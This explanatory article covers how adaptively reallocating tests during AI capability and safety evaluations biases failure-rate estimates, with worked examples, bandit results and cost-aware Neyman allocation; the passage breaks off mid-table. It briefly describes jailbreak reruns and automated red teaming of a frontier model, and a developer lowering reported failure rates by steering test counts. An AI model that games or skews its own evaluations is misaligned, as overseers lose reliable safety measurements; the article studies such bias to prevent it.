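# Reallocating effort during AI capability and safety evaluations without biasing the estimate

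## How a staged evaluation works and what it estimates

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of tests that measures what the system can do, or how often it does something its developer wants to prevent. Evaluators often run these tests in stages. They first try a little of everything, then spend the remaining money and time where the early results suggest it will be most useful, such as on harder tasks, a hazard category that has already produced failures, or a model whose scores vary from run to run. This saves money, but the early results then partly determine which later results are collected, so a plain average of all the results may not accurately estimate what the evaluator set out to measure.

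### The parts of a staged run

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its assistant gives help that the company's rules forbid. Ordinary office requests make up 90% of the assistant's traffic, and security-related requests make up the other 10%. The assistant gives forbidden help on 1% of the office requests and 20% of the security-related ones. The evaluator knows the mix of traffic but not these failure rates, and has money for 1,000 tests.

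The *estimand* is the quantity that the evaluation is meant to estimate. Here it is the failure rate over the real mix of requests, which is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The two groups of requests are *strata*, groups of test items that the evaluator samples and scores separately. Each stratum has a *weight*, its share in the estimand. Evaluators choose the weights based on what they think matters. A developer that worries mainly about hostile users could give security requests a weight of one half, which would raise the estimand to 10.5% for the same assistant.

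The choice of estimand can matter more than the amount of testing. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, on construction-finance tasks. Each model gets five attempts at each of 40 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeds on 67% of attempts, but it succeeds on all five attempts for only 38% of tasks. The lower figure is more relevant to a finance controller who needs the same job done properly every month.

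The example also separates two layers of testing. An *item* is one task or prompt, and an *attempt* is one run of the model at that item. The same item can yield different responses on different attempts, as Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, points out; Pilditch works at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. New items and new attempts at old items do not buy the same information. If an evaluator draws *m* items from a large pool and gives each *k* attempts, the variance of the average score (its random spread, on which more below) is

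B / m + W / (m × k)

where B measures how much success rates differ from item to item, and W how much outcomes differ between attempts at the same item. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. Take a model that always solves half of the items in the pool and never solves the other half. If the evaluator spreads 200 attempts over 200 items, the average score typically lands about 3.5 percentage points from the truth. Five attempts at each of 40 items also make 200, but the typical distance is then 7.9 points, exactly what 40 single attempts would have given. (The B term disappears if the evaluator only wants the score on the benchmark's own items and runs all of them.)

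Real benchmarks differ in this respect. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks that require proofs of advanced mathematics in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. It repeated the test three times for two of the models on a panel of 72 tasks. For each model, 69 of the 72 tasks gave the same result every time, so more attempts would have added little information. Repetition mattered a good deal in *CFAgentBench*, although success there also clustered on particular tasks. If DeepSeek-V3.1 had had the same 67% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all five attempts on only about 14% of them.

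The remaining parts concern how the evaluator spends the budget. The cost of a test can differ widely between strata. A security task that occupies an agent for an hour on an isolated computer costs far more than a one-line office request. The *allocation rule* sets how many tests each stratum or item gets. A *stage* is a part of the run during which the items, the procedure and the allocation rule stay the same. It is close to what survey statisticians call a design phase, as defined in a passage that Tourangeau quotes in *Science and survey management*. A *monitored indicator* is a figure that the evaluator watches during the run and that can trigger a change of effort, such as cost, score spread or failures so far.

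In the running example, the evaluator might begin with 100 tests in each stratum, count the failures, and assign three quarters of the remaining 800 tests to the stratum with more failures. That will almost always be security requests, which will then receive 700 of the 1,000 tests in total. The *stopping rule* determines when testing ends, and may be a budget or a condition such as "stop when the margin of error falls below two points".

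Finally, the *estimator* is the rule that turns results into a single number. The *pooled mean* divides the total number of failures by the total number of tests. A stratified estimator computes the share of failures within each stratum, multiplies each share by the stratum's weight, and adds the products.

### Bias, variance, mean squared error and coverage

*Bias* is the difference between an estimate's average over many repetitions of the whole procedure and the true value. With 700 security tests and 300 office tests, the evaluator should expect about 140 failures from the security tests and 3 from the office tests. The pooled mean will average 14.3%, which is 11.4 percentage points above the true value of 2.9%. Running ten times as many tests in the same proportions would not change this bias. The stratified estimator avoids it by giving each stratum its proper weight, although the share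 of failures *within* a stratum can still be biased when the evaluator uses results to decide the allocation.

*Variance* describes how much an estimate scatters around its average. If the evaluator runs 100 security tests on an assistant that fails 20% of them, the estimate will often come out at 17% or 23% by chance. The standard deviation of the estimate, which is the square root of the variance, is 4 percentage points. Halving it to 2 points takes four times as many tests, or 400.

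*Mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. An unbiased estimator with a standard deviation of 4 points has a mean squared error of 16. An estimator that runs 2 points too high on average but has a standard deviation of only 3 points has a mean squared error of 4 + 9 = 13, and will usually be closer to the truth. Accepting a little bias to reduce scatter can be worthwhile, depending on how the number will be used. For a safety decision, a bias of two points in the reassuring direction may be worse than a wider scatter on both sides.

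*Coverage* is how often the intervals produced by a given procedure contain the true value. A 95% interval should contain it in 95 of 100 repetitions, but some do not. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, where the standard error is the estimate's standard deviation as estimated from the data. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests and the evaluator runs 100 tests. In about 37% of repetitions, no failures will occur. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero and excludes the true rate of 1%. The actual coverage of this 95% interval is about 63%.

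All four measures describe a procedure, including its allocation and stopping rules, and a single result is not enough to determine any of them. Two evaluators with identical data may need to report different margins of error if one fixed the number of tests in advance and the other stopped when the results looked stable.

### Where to test next, when to stop, and whether to change the test

Evaluators make three decisions during a staged run and can easily confuse them. One is where to test next, which changes only the number of tests that each stratum or item receives. The tests stay the same, so results from before and after the change still measure the same thing, and evaluators need to weight them correctly.

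The decision about when to stop determines how much evidence an evaluation collects. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses language models as judges to grade the agents' work. In early experiments the judges' average scores differed by no more than 0.6% across three independent runs, so *OSWorld-Pro* ran each judge only once to save money. The monitored indicator was the spread between runs, and cutting repetitions seems reasonable when that spread is so small. A rule written in advance would also settle what to do at a spread of 2% or 5%, when a single run would still save money but be harder to justify.

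*Elicitation* is the prompts, tools, attempts and compute that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Changing it changes the test itself, and so changes what the score means. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on the same 341 tasks with the same $200 budget per task, once in their own agent software and once in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It solved 211 tasks in their software and 218 in Claude Code. When they took away the tool that compiles a full project, Gemini 3.7 Flash went from solving 36–38 tasks on the panel of 72 to solving 24. Averaging runs with and without that tool would give a score that doesn't match any setting people use.

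Stopping early can mean ending the whole run or ending a single attempt. An evaluator who stops drawing new items has less evidence about the same question, but one who cuts each attempt short changes the question. In *AutoformBench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 79 tasks by the time it filled its first context window, the stretch of text that a model can handle at once. The software then condensed the history so the model could continue, and it eventually solved 180. GPT-6 Astra solved all of its 281 tasks within the first window. Adding a shorter limit per attempt halfway through a run to save resources would have lowered DeepSeek's score by more than half and left GPT-6 Astra's unchanged. Arnal and colleagues report the number of tasks solved at each level of spending, which makes the limit an explicit part of the estimand.

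### Estimating a rate, deciding on a threshold, or finding any failure

The right way to divide effort depends on what the result is for. To estimate a rate, such as the 2.9% above, the evaluator needs enough tests in every stratum with substantial weight, including those where failures are rare. The estimate should have small bias and small variance, and its confidence intervals should contain the true rate as often as stated.

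Deciding whether a failure rate is above a threshold can take fewer tests than estimating the rate precisely, or sometimes far more. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if the rate exceeds 10%. If 25 of the first 50 tests fail, the margin of error runs from about 36% to 64%, which is too wide for a good estimate but far enough above 10% to make the decision clear. If the true rate is 9%, however, the evaluator will need more than 3,000 tests to bring the margin down to one percentage point either way. Effort should therefore go to measurements that are still close to the threshold. Wrongly placing a result above the threshold also has different consequences from wrongly placing it below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion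 document written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI adds that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

Evaluators who only want to find failures don't need weights. Red teamers, who attack a system to expose its weak points, try the attacks they expect to work and then try variations on those that do. If 40 of their 500 attempts succeed, they have shown that the safeguards can be beaten and given the developer 40 cases to fix. But the 8% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter the fault, because it depends on the red team's skill and persistence as much as on the model. A summary that lists it beside real failure rates invites readers to treat it as one.

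### What a frontier evaluation costs

Evaluators reallocate effort because they cannot afford to test everything many times. In Pilditch's example, a suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item, takes one million calls to a single model. Comparing it with a second model doubles the number, and each new release requires another round of calls.

Falling prices have not made the best models cheaper to evaluate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark records with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. For some models, running SWE-bench Verified, a test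 of software repair, cost thousands of dollars. The paper had only 21 price points for that benchmark, and the average cost of running it stayed roughly flat, so the increase is better established for the leading models than for evaluation as a whole.

Costs reported in 2026 vary widely with the model and the type of task. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on earth science and natural hazards, lists $3,271.57 for its run of Claude Fable 5, $2,501.58 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $44.19 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In *CFAgentBench*, all 200 attempts together cost less than $3 for each open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run), and would cost an estimated $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8. Long agent tasks can cost far more. *AutoformBench* capped spending at $200 on each of its 341 tasks, so one attempt at every task could cost up to $68,200 per model, or $613,800 for the 3,069 attempts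 across all nine models. Five attempts per task, as in *CFAgentBench*, would have raised the limit for a single model to $341,000.

These calculations explain why some evaluators run each task only once, which can otherwise look careless. Arnal and colleagues scored one attempt per model and task because attempts are long and expensive. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that the original OSWorld benchmark relied on a single run because a run cost up to thousands of dollars per model and because the benchmark's creators expected little variation over more than 300 independent tasks.

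In *AutoformBench*, all nine models solved 129 of the 341 tasks, and none solved another 59. Those 188 tasks didn't help distinguish the models, so a researcher who only wanted a ranking could have spent the money for them on the other 153. But nobody knew which tasks those were until the runs were over, and a researcher who wanted the overall solve rate needed all 341.

### How evaluators divide effort now

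Automated tests still usually use a fixed budget. Pilditch describes evaluations that test every item the same number of times, even after the estimates have become precise, and offers software called optstop that ends testing early where they have. *AutoformBench* also uses a fixed budget. Its main run gives each task one attempt, under the same spending cap for all models, and a smaller study repeats the test on a panel of 72 tasks spanning all 24 textbooks behind the benchmark. Both models in that study get the same panel, and the paper records the random seed used to select it, so outsiders can check that the researchers did not pick convenient tasks.

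Evaluating dangerous capabilities involves a harder step, from cheap automated tests to expensive human ones. Under OpenAI's framework, every model within scope first goes through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests that stand in for the capability of concern. OpenAI decides beforehand what score counts as a warning. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, receives a report of the results and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "Deep Dive". A deep dive may include red teaming by human experts, consultations, laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outside organisations.

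OpenAI wrote down the rule for the automated stage in advance but left the decision to move to the human stage to judgment. Under its framework, a deep dive is appropriate "if SAG needs additional evidence" for its recommendation. The chapter on measuring capabilities gives no score that makes a deep dive compulsory. It also does not say whether expert red teaming should come before a laboratory study, or how many experts or trial participants would be enough. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same kinds of evidence and also sets performance levels for the automated tests beforehand. Its section on accepting risk gives no condition for moving from automated tests to experts.

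When OpenAI evaluated Astra, a model it was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, early results led to more testing and immediate precautions without requiring a precise estimate of the model's capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. This finding was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI continued testing, paused work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release.

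OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes two kinds of tests of the finished model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked, and it ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attack systems. The tests were meant to check known faults and find new ones, so neither sample represents ordinary use.

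OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the 2025 text may not describe its later practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model can advance. These are steps in the life of a product, and each may contain several stages of testing in the statistical sense.

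A good argument for leaving the deep dive to judgment is that automated tests measure proxies, and experts may notice something that no score threshold would have caught. But the 2025 rules treat the two possible errors of the automated stage differently. The group can correct a score that is too high by luck by ordering a deep dive, whereas if the score is too low, it may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action, leaving the mistake uncorrected. Calculating how often that happens requires knowing what the group would have done with results it never saw, and a rule based on judgment does not specify that.

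## Why shifting effort in response to results can bias the average

In OpenAI's staged process, a score that is too low by chance can end the inquiry, leaving the error uncorrected. An ordinary average has a similar problem whenever the first results determine how many more tests to run. The average will then miss the true rate in a predictable direction, even if every test is fair and the evaluator counts every result honestly.

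### Ten prompts, then thirty or five

Suppose a model fails on 5% of the prompts in one hazard category. The evaluator runs ten prompts. If the model fails on any of them, the category looks worrying, so the evaluator runs 30 more. If it fails on none, the evaluator runs only 5 more. The evaluator then reports the failure rate across all the prompts run.

The chance that all ten prompts pass is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 59.9%, so 40.1% of runs start with at least one failure.

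If the first 10 prompts produce no failures, the other 5 produce 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 failures on average. The average failure rate over all 15 prompts is then 0.25 / 15, or 1.67%.

The first 10 prompts produce 0.5 failures on average across all runs. All of these failures occur in the 40.1% of runs that did not start clean, so those runs average 0.5 / 0.401 = 1.25 failures in their first 10 prompts. The next 30 prompts add an average of 1.5, which makes 2.75 failures in 40 prompts, or 6.87%.

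Weighting the two figures by how often they occur gives 0.599 × 1.67% + 0.401 × 6.87%, or about 3.75%. An evaluator who looks hardest where the model fails will, on average, report a rate a quarter below the truth. The same steps work for other rules:

| What the evaluator does after ten prompts | Average report after a clean start | Average report after a failure | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
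| 30 more if any failed, 5 more if none did | 1.67% | 6.87% | 3.75% |
| 5 more if any failed, 30 more if none did | 3.75% | 9.97% | 6.25% |
| 30 more if any failed, stop if none did | 0% | 6.87% | 2.75% |
| 15 more in every case | 3.00% | 7.98% | 5.00% |

If an evaluator always runs 15 more prompts, the estimated failure rate is too low after a lucky first stage and too high after an unlucky one, and the two errors cancel on average. If the evaluator instead runs 30 more prompts after seeing failures and only 5 after a clean result, the average is too low, because the new prompts dilute high first-stage results more than low ones. Running more prompts to double-check clean results has the opposite effect and overstates the rate. Dropping a clean category altogether is the worst of these rules. The same problem occurs in small drug trials that end when too few of the first patients respond.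 *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* explains that such a trial stops without a chance to correct the downward error.

Following failures uses 25 prompts on average, the same as the fixed rule, and its typical error (root mean squared error) is 4.3 percentage points, against 4.4 for the fixed rule. But 46% of runs end with 15 prompts and no failures, whereas a fixed 25 prompts would show no failures in only 28% of runs. Averaging the reports from 40 such categories reduces the random scatter to about 0.65 points but leaves the bias at 1.25 points.

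Weighting the strata properly corrected the pooled mean in the example of office and security requests, but it does not remove this error. If the evaluator shifted effort toward strata where failures appeared, the estimated failure rate within each stratum is still too low.

### The covariance formula

The table's results all follow from one short formula. Let μ be the true rate, Y₁ the failure rate in the first stage and Y₂ the failure rate in the second. Let w be the first stage's share of the whole sample, so w is 10/40 = 0.25 if the evaluator adds 30 prompts and 10/15 = 0.667 if the evaluator adds 5. The pooled mean is then

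w × Y₁ + (1 − w) × Y₂

Once the first stage is over, w and Y₁ are known numbers and only Y₂ is still open. The second-stage prompts are fresh draws from the same category, so the expected value of Y₂ is μ whatever happened before. Given the first stage, the pooled mean therefore has the expected value

μ + w × (Y₁ − μ)

Averaging over all possible first stages, and using the fact that Y₁ itself averages μ, gives

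bias = average of w × (Y₁ − μ) = Cov(w, Y₁)

The covariance on the right is positive if the first stage tends to have a larger share of the sample when its result is high, and negative if it tends to when its result is low. Broberg and Miller (2016), in *Conditional Estimation in Two-stage Adaptive Designs*, state this result for clinical trials and credit it to Brannath and colleagues (2006).

Each stage is unbiased on its own. The first ten prompts give 5% on average, and so does the second stage whenever it is run. The bias arises only because the weight given to each stage depends on the first result, so one way to combine the stages without bias is to choose the weights in advance.

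In the ten-prompt example w takes only two values, and the covariance simplifies to

(w after a failure − w after a clean start) × p × (1 − p)¹⁰

where p is the true failure rate. With p = 5% this is (0.25 − 0.667) × 0.05 × 0.599 = −0.0125, the 1.25 points found above. Reversing the rule reverses the sign. The formula also shows who should worry most. As a share of the true rate, the bias is 4% when the model fails on 20% of prompts, 25% when it fails on 5%, and 38% when it fails on 1%. Rare failures suffer most because most first stages show none of them.

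*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that for any distribution of scores, not only pass/fail, the pooled mean is too low on average if the second stage grows with the first-stage average, and too high if it shrinks with it. Researchers who study how people learn from experience call the downward bias the hot stove effect. Someone who has a bad first experience avoids repeating it and never finds out that it was bad luck. In one example, the true average is zero and the standard deviation is one. Each learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 59% of them are below zero.

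*Precision of maximum likelihood estimation in adaptive designs* (Graf, Gutjahr and Brannath, 2015) identifies the rule that produces the most bias with two stages and normally distributed data. Under this rule, the evaluator stops whenever the first result is above the true value and continues indefinitely whenever it is below. Even then, the bias is only about 0.4 of the first stage's standard error, and requiring the second stage to be at least as large as the first halves that limit. If a model fails on 20% of requests and the first stage has 100 tests, the limits are about 1.6 and 0.8 percentage points. They are less exact for very small pass/fail samples. The bias in the ten-prompt example is 0.18 standard errors, slightly above the maximum of 0.17 given by the normal formula for its sample sizes.

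The direction of the bias can also change within a single rule, such as one that concentrates effort on results close to a threshold. Broberg and Miller study a trial with such a rule: the sample stays small if the first result is poor, grows if it is promising, and returns to the planned size if it is very promising. The bias is negative near the lower cut-off, where the sample grows with the result, and positive near the upper one, where it shrinks. If a safety threshold lies between the two cut-offs, the pooled mean will make a true rate near the lower cut-off look lower and one near the upper cut-off look higher, so borderline cases will look clearer than they are.

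In its guidance to drug trial sponsors, the US Food and Drug Administration calls it desirable to report estimates that reduce or remove this bias, according to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022).

For runs with any number of stages, Bowden and Trippa (2015) show in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* that the bias equals minus the covariance between the final estimate and its sample size, divided by the average sample size. This holds because each test has an expected failure rate of μ when the evaluator decides to run it, so total failures average μ times the average number of tests, however the evaluator decides when to continue. If 40 categories all fail at 5% and the evaluator runs more prompts in those where failures appear, dividing all the failures by all the prompts will give very nearly 5%, while averaging the 40 reported rates will give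 3.75%. Combining the counts this way does not fix the bias in general, because categories rarely share one failure rate, and the combined rate then gives more weight to those that fail most.

### When categories compete for one budget

Most evaluators have a fixed budget, so more tests for one category means fewer for another. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after slot machines. Someone must repeatedly choose among several options without knowing their payoffs in advance. A red team choosing among attack methods faces this problem, as does an evaluator moving tests towards the hazard category with the most failures.

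*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that every option's average is biased downward or unbiased if the selection rule meets two conditions. The first, called *Exploit*, is that if the rule picks an option, it would also have picked that option had its average so far been higher and everything else been the same. The second concerns irrelevant options: when the rule does not pick an option, that option's exact results do not affect which of the others it picks. An evaluator who moves from biology to malware because of a failure on phishing breaks this second condition. With only two options, Exploit is enough.

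As in the ten-prompt example, an option with lucky early results gets more draws, which pull its average back towards the truth, while an option with unlucky early results gets few, so its average stays low. The bias disappears only if the number of draws an option gets does not depend on its own results.

Nie and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Take two attack methods, A and B, which each succeed half the time. The red team tries each once and gives the third attempt to the method with the better record, or to A if they are level. Half the time A succeeds at first, gets the third attempt, and ends with an average of 0.75. A quarter of the time both methods fail, A gets the third attempt as the tie-breaker, and it ends with an average of 0.25. In the remaining quarter A fails and B succeeds, so A stays at zero. The overall average for A is 0.4375, which is 0.0625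 too low. Their general formula for A is

bias = −½ × μ_A × (1 − μ_A) × μ_B

where μ_A and μ_B are the true success rates. The estimate for B is also 0.0625 too low, so three attempts make both methods look weaker than they are.

Stratified estimates can be biased in the same way. Suppose two hazard categories both have a true failure rate of 5%. The evaluator runs 20 tests in each, then gives another 60 to the category with more failures, choosing at random if they tie. Each category's reported rate will average about 4.0%, so no choice of stratum weights can bring the total back to 5%. The bias occurs only when chance can change which category gets the extra tests. In the office and security example, the same kind of rule adds almost no bias, because the two failure rates are so far apart that the split is almost certain before the run begins.

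Long runs do not always remove this bias. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the bias left by UCB1, a standard bandit rule. UCB1 draws from the option with the highest index, which is the option's average so far plus a bonus of √(2 log t / n), where t is the total number of draws so far and n is the number from that option. The bonus grows while an option goes undrawn, so an option with an unlucky start has some chance of being drawn again and having its average corrected.

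For options tied for best, the bias is comparable to the standard error and shrinks relative to it only as 1/√(log T), where T is the length of the run. By their formula, the bias with three tied options and a standard deviation of 0.99 is about 0.36 standard errors after 1,000 draws and still 0.25 after a million. Pass/fail scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which roughly halves these figures. For clearly inferior options, the bias shrinks with the square of the standard error, so it soon becomes negligible compared with the uncertainty from having few draws. The bias is smaller still for a single best option, because UCB1 ends up drawing from it almost all the time.

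Wang and colleagues also calculate how this affects a statistical test. With 1,000 draws and three tied options, a test that should wrongly conclude "the true value is below this limit" 5% of the time does so 6.8% of the time. With 10,000 draws, the rate is still 6.6%. If the scores are failure rates, an evaluator would use this test to conclude that the failure rate is acceptably low. Two-sided intervals are affected much less, because the errors at the two ends largely cancel. These test results assume normally distributed scores, and rules other than UCB1 will give different numbers. But ties for the worst failure rate are plausible when several hazard categories share one underlying weakness, and developers most want to measure those categories.

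### Which indicators are safe to watch

The covariance formula can be used to check whether shifting effort in response to any monitored indicator would bias the average. If the indicator doesn't help predict whether the first-stage result is above or below the truth, then w and Y₁ are uncorrelated and the pooled mean within a stratum stays unbiased.

An evaluator can safely use information fixed before scoring to set the number of tests, as long as that number doesn't change afterward. This information includes list prices, time limits, the length or subject of a prompt, and the answers of a cheaper surrogate model. Using it can still change the mix of items, so an evaluator who samples long prompts twice as often must give each one half the weight when computing the average.

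Using costs observed during the first stage to reallocate effort can bias the average, because those costs partly depend on the scores. An agent that is stuck may keep working until it reaches its limit, while one that succeeds stops early. A surrogate creates the same problem if the evaluator retrains it on the tested model's first results.

The spread of the scores is a harder case, because noisy strata need more tests and evaluators therefore have a legitimate reason to watch it. If the scores are normally distributed, choosing the size of the second stage from the observed variance doesn't bias the average. The mean and variance of a normal sample are independent, so the size of the second stage has zero covariance with the error in the first stage's mean.

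However, the variance must be calculated within a single group. In some drug trials, statisticians choose the second-stage sample size without knowing which patients had which treatment, so they calculate one variance for everyone, which also includes the difference between the two treatments. *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment* shows that if a larger variance leads to a larger second stage, the estimated difference is too small on average unless the true difference is zero. An evaluator comparing two models could introduce the same bias by using the variance of both models' combined scores to decide how many more to collect.

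With pass/fail scores the protection disappears. If a share y of the first-stage tests fail, their observed variance is y × (1 − y), so watching the variance amounts to watching the failure rate. What happens next depends on which end of the scale the true rate is near:

- Near 0, a first stage with unusually many failures has a higher variance and earns more tests. High results get diluted, low ones stay, and the pooled mean is too low.
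- Near 1, a first stage with unusually many failures has a lower variance and earns fewer tests. High results stay, low ones get diluted, and the pooled mean is too high.

The two effects balance when the true rate is exactly one half. At any other rate, the bias pushes the estimate towards the nearer end of the scale, so a fairly safe model looks safer and a benchmark score of 95% looks higher. The ten-prompt rule is already almost a variance rule, since ten results vary only if at least one prompt fails and at least one passes. Under this rule, the average estimate is 3.75% for a true rate of 5% and, by symmetry, 96.25% for a true rate of 95%.

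A formula for the size follows from the covariance. Suppose the evaluator makes the total number of tests N proportional to the observed variance. A small rise in y then raises N by the fraction (1 − 2p) / (p × (1 − p)) for each unit of the rise, and lowers w by the same fraction. Multiplying this by the variance of the first-stage result, which is p × (1 − p) divided by the number of first-stage tests, gives

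bias ≈ −(1 − 2p) / N

If the model fails on 5% of prompts and N is around 200, the estimate is about 0.45 percentage points too low. Making N proportional to the standard deviation instead, as in Neyman allocation, halves the bias. Both figures are approximate and assume that the first stage is large enough to contain several failures. With fewer failures, the bias can be larger.

Scores on a longer scale fall between these cases, and the bias depends on whether their distribution is lopsided. The covariance between a sample's mean and its variance is proportional to the skewness of the scores, which is zero for any symmetric distribution. If a judge usually gives 4 out of 4 and occasionally gives 2, low first averages come with high variances and lead to more tests, so the pooled mean is slightly too high.

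### Variance-driven budgets for LLM judges

Some evaluations, such as *OSWorld-Pro*, use language models as judges (LLM judges). A judge can give the same answer different scores on different occasions, so evaluators ask it several times and average the scores. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of queries among many prompt-response pairs to minimize the worst error on any single pair.

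The ROBIN-HOOD algorithm first queries every pair the same number of times and estimates the variance of each pair's scores. It inflates each estimate to allow for uncertainty, then repeatedly sends the next query to the pair with the largest ratio of inflated variance to queries already received. Finally, it reports the plain average of all the scores for each pair, including those used to allocate queries.

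ROBIN-HOOD works well for its purpose. Saha and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, and collected 30 scores per pair from each of two small models. They simulated judging by drawing from those stored scores. When GPT-4.1 nano judged helpfulness, ROBIN-HOOD's worst error after 50,000 queries was 0.265 points on the 0-to-4 scale, compared with 0.413 for an equal split. The equal split's worst error was still 0.291 after 100,000 queries, so ROBIN-HOOD reached similar accuracy with about half as many queries.

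If the scores have normally distributed noise, the algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, every pair's average is within a stated bound of its true value. This bound shrinks with the square root of the budget. Saha and colleagues do not claim that the averages are unbiased, but under their assumption of normal noise, the averages would be. The argument from independence still holds when the algorithm updates after every query, because its choices depend only on variances and query counts.

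But the judges in the experiments gave whole numbers from 0 to 4, which cannot be normally distributed. Saha and colleagues say the analysis extends to other kinds of noise, given suitable bounds on the variance estimates. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, find that this is not straightforward. The original proof uses bounds that keep the estimated variance within a certain percentage of the true one, and these do not carry over in general to scores limited to a fixed range. For a pair whose scores hardly vary, such a bound could require a very large number of first-stage queries.

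ROBIN-HOOD inflates its estimates of variation by multiplying them, so an estimate of zero stays at zero. A pair whose first scores are all identical therefore gets no more queries while any other pair shows variation. A stratum with no failures in its pilot has the same problem. Lee and colleagues avoid it by adding a fixed amount to every estimated standard deviation, so that even a pair with identical first scores receives further queries.

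How much the bias matters depends on how the evaluator uses the averages. Consider a judge that gives pass/fail verdicts on 1,000 answers, each with a 20% chance of a "fail" verdict on any query. If the evaluator allocates queries in proportion to the observed variance, with about 50 per answer overall, each average will be roughly 1.2 percentage points too low. That is small compared with the standard error of 5.7 points for a single answer. But the standard error of the overall failure rate across all 1,000 answers is only about 0.2 points, so the bias is the main source of error there. Saha and colleagues measure the worst error on a single pair and the correlation with human ratings. Neither would reveal a small shift shared by all the pairs, because larger individual errors would hide it in the first measure and it would not change the correlation.

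## Settle the allocation before scoring begins

All of these biases arise because early scores affect how many more scores the evaluator collects. Evaluators can prevent this by writing down the number of tests for every stratum before they run any. Each stage's share of the sample is then a constant, so it has zero covariance with the results and the stratified estimate is unbiased.

Ordinary margins of error also apply. If stratum j has weight q_j, n_j tests and an observed standard deviation of s_j, the standard error of the stratified estimate is

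√( Σ q_j² × s_j² / n_j )

The evaluator can look at the results as often as they like during the run, provided that they don't change the run in response. Even then, the textbook confidence interval has poor coverage when failures are very rare. Exact intervals for pass/fail counts avoid that problem, but they also assume that the number of tests did not depend on the results.

A fixed plan is also easy to audit. An outside auditor needs only the plan, the random seed and the results to check that the evaluator ran the 250 tests they promised and reported all of them. If the evaluator changed the plan during testing, the auditor has to work out what the evaluator had seen at each decision and what they would have done if they had seen something different.

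Settling the allocation first also keeps the evaluator from steering the result once scoring begins. A developer testing its own model has reason to prefer a low failure rate, and it can get one without falsifying anything if it can extend testing in some categories and end it early in others. In the ten-prompt example, closing a category after a clean start lowered the average reported failure rate from 5% to 2.75%. A developer can still choose flattering items or weights before the run, but anyone can see those choices in the plan.

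According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit, which tests AI agents on long tasks, often has to restart runs because its software breaks or a task needs fixing. An evaluation plan can allow for restarts if the rule for repeating an attempt doesn't depend on whether the attempt succeeded, since repeating only the failures would push the score up.

### How to divide the money

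A fixed plan can still put more effort where it reduces the error most. The best division depends on each stratum's weight q_j, the standard deviation σ_j of its scores and the cost c_j of one test:

n_j = budget × (q_j × σ_j / √c_j) / Σ (q_k × σ_k × √c_k)

This is the cost-adjusted form of *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who wrote about it in 1934. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) uses it as the benchmark for estimation with a fixed budget.

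The formula follows from comparing the variance reduction per dollar in each stratum. Stratum j adds q_j² × σ_j² / n_j to the variance, so one more test there reduces the variance by about q_j² × σ_j² / n_j². Dividing by c_j gives the reduction per dollar. If this figure were higher in one stratum than in another, moving money to the first would lower the variance, so the best plan makes it equal across strata. Solving for n_j makes it proportional to q_j × σ_j / √c_j.

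Suppose two strata have equal weight and the evaluator has $1,000 to spend. The first contains questions that a program can grade for $1 each, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The second contains agent tasks that cost $25 each, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. For pass/fail scores, these standard deviations correspond to failure rates of 50% and 10%. The sum in the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 1, so the formula gives 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 tests in the first stratum and 1,000 × 0.15 / 5 = 30 in the second.

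| Plan | Tests at $1 | Tests at $25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
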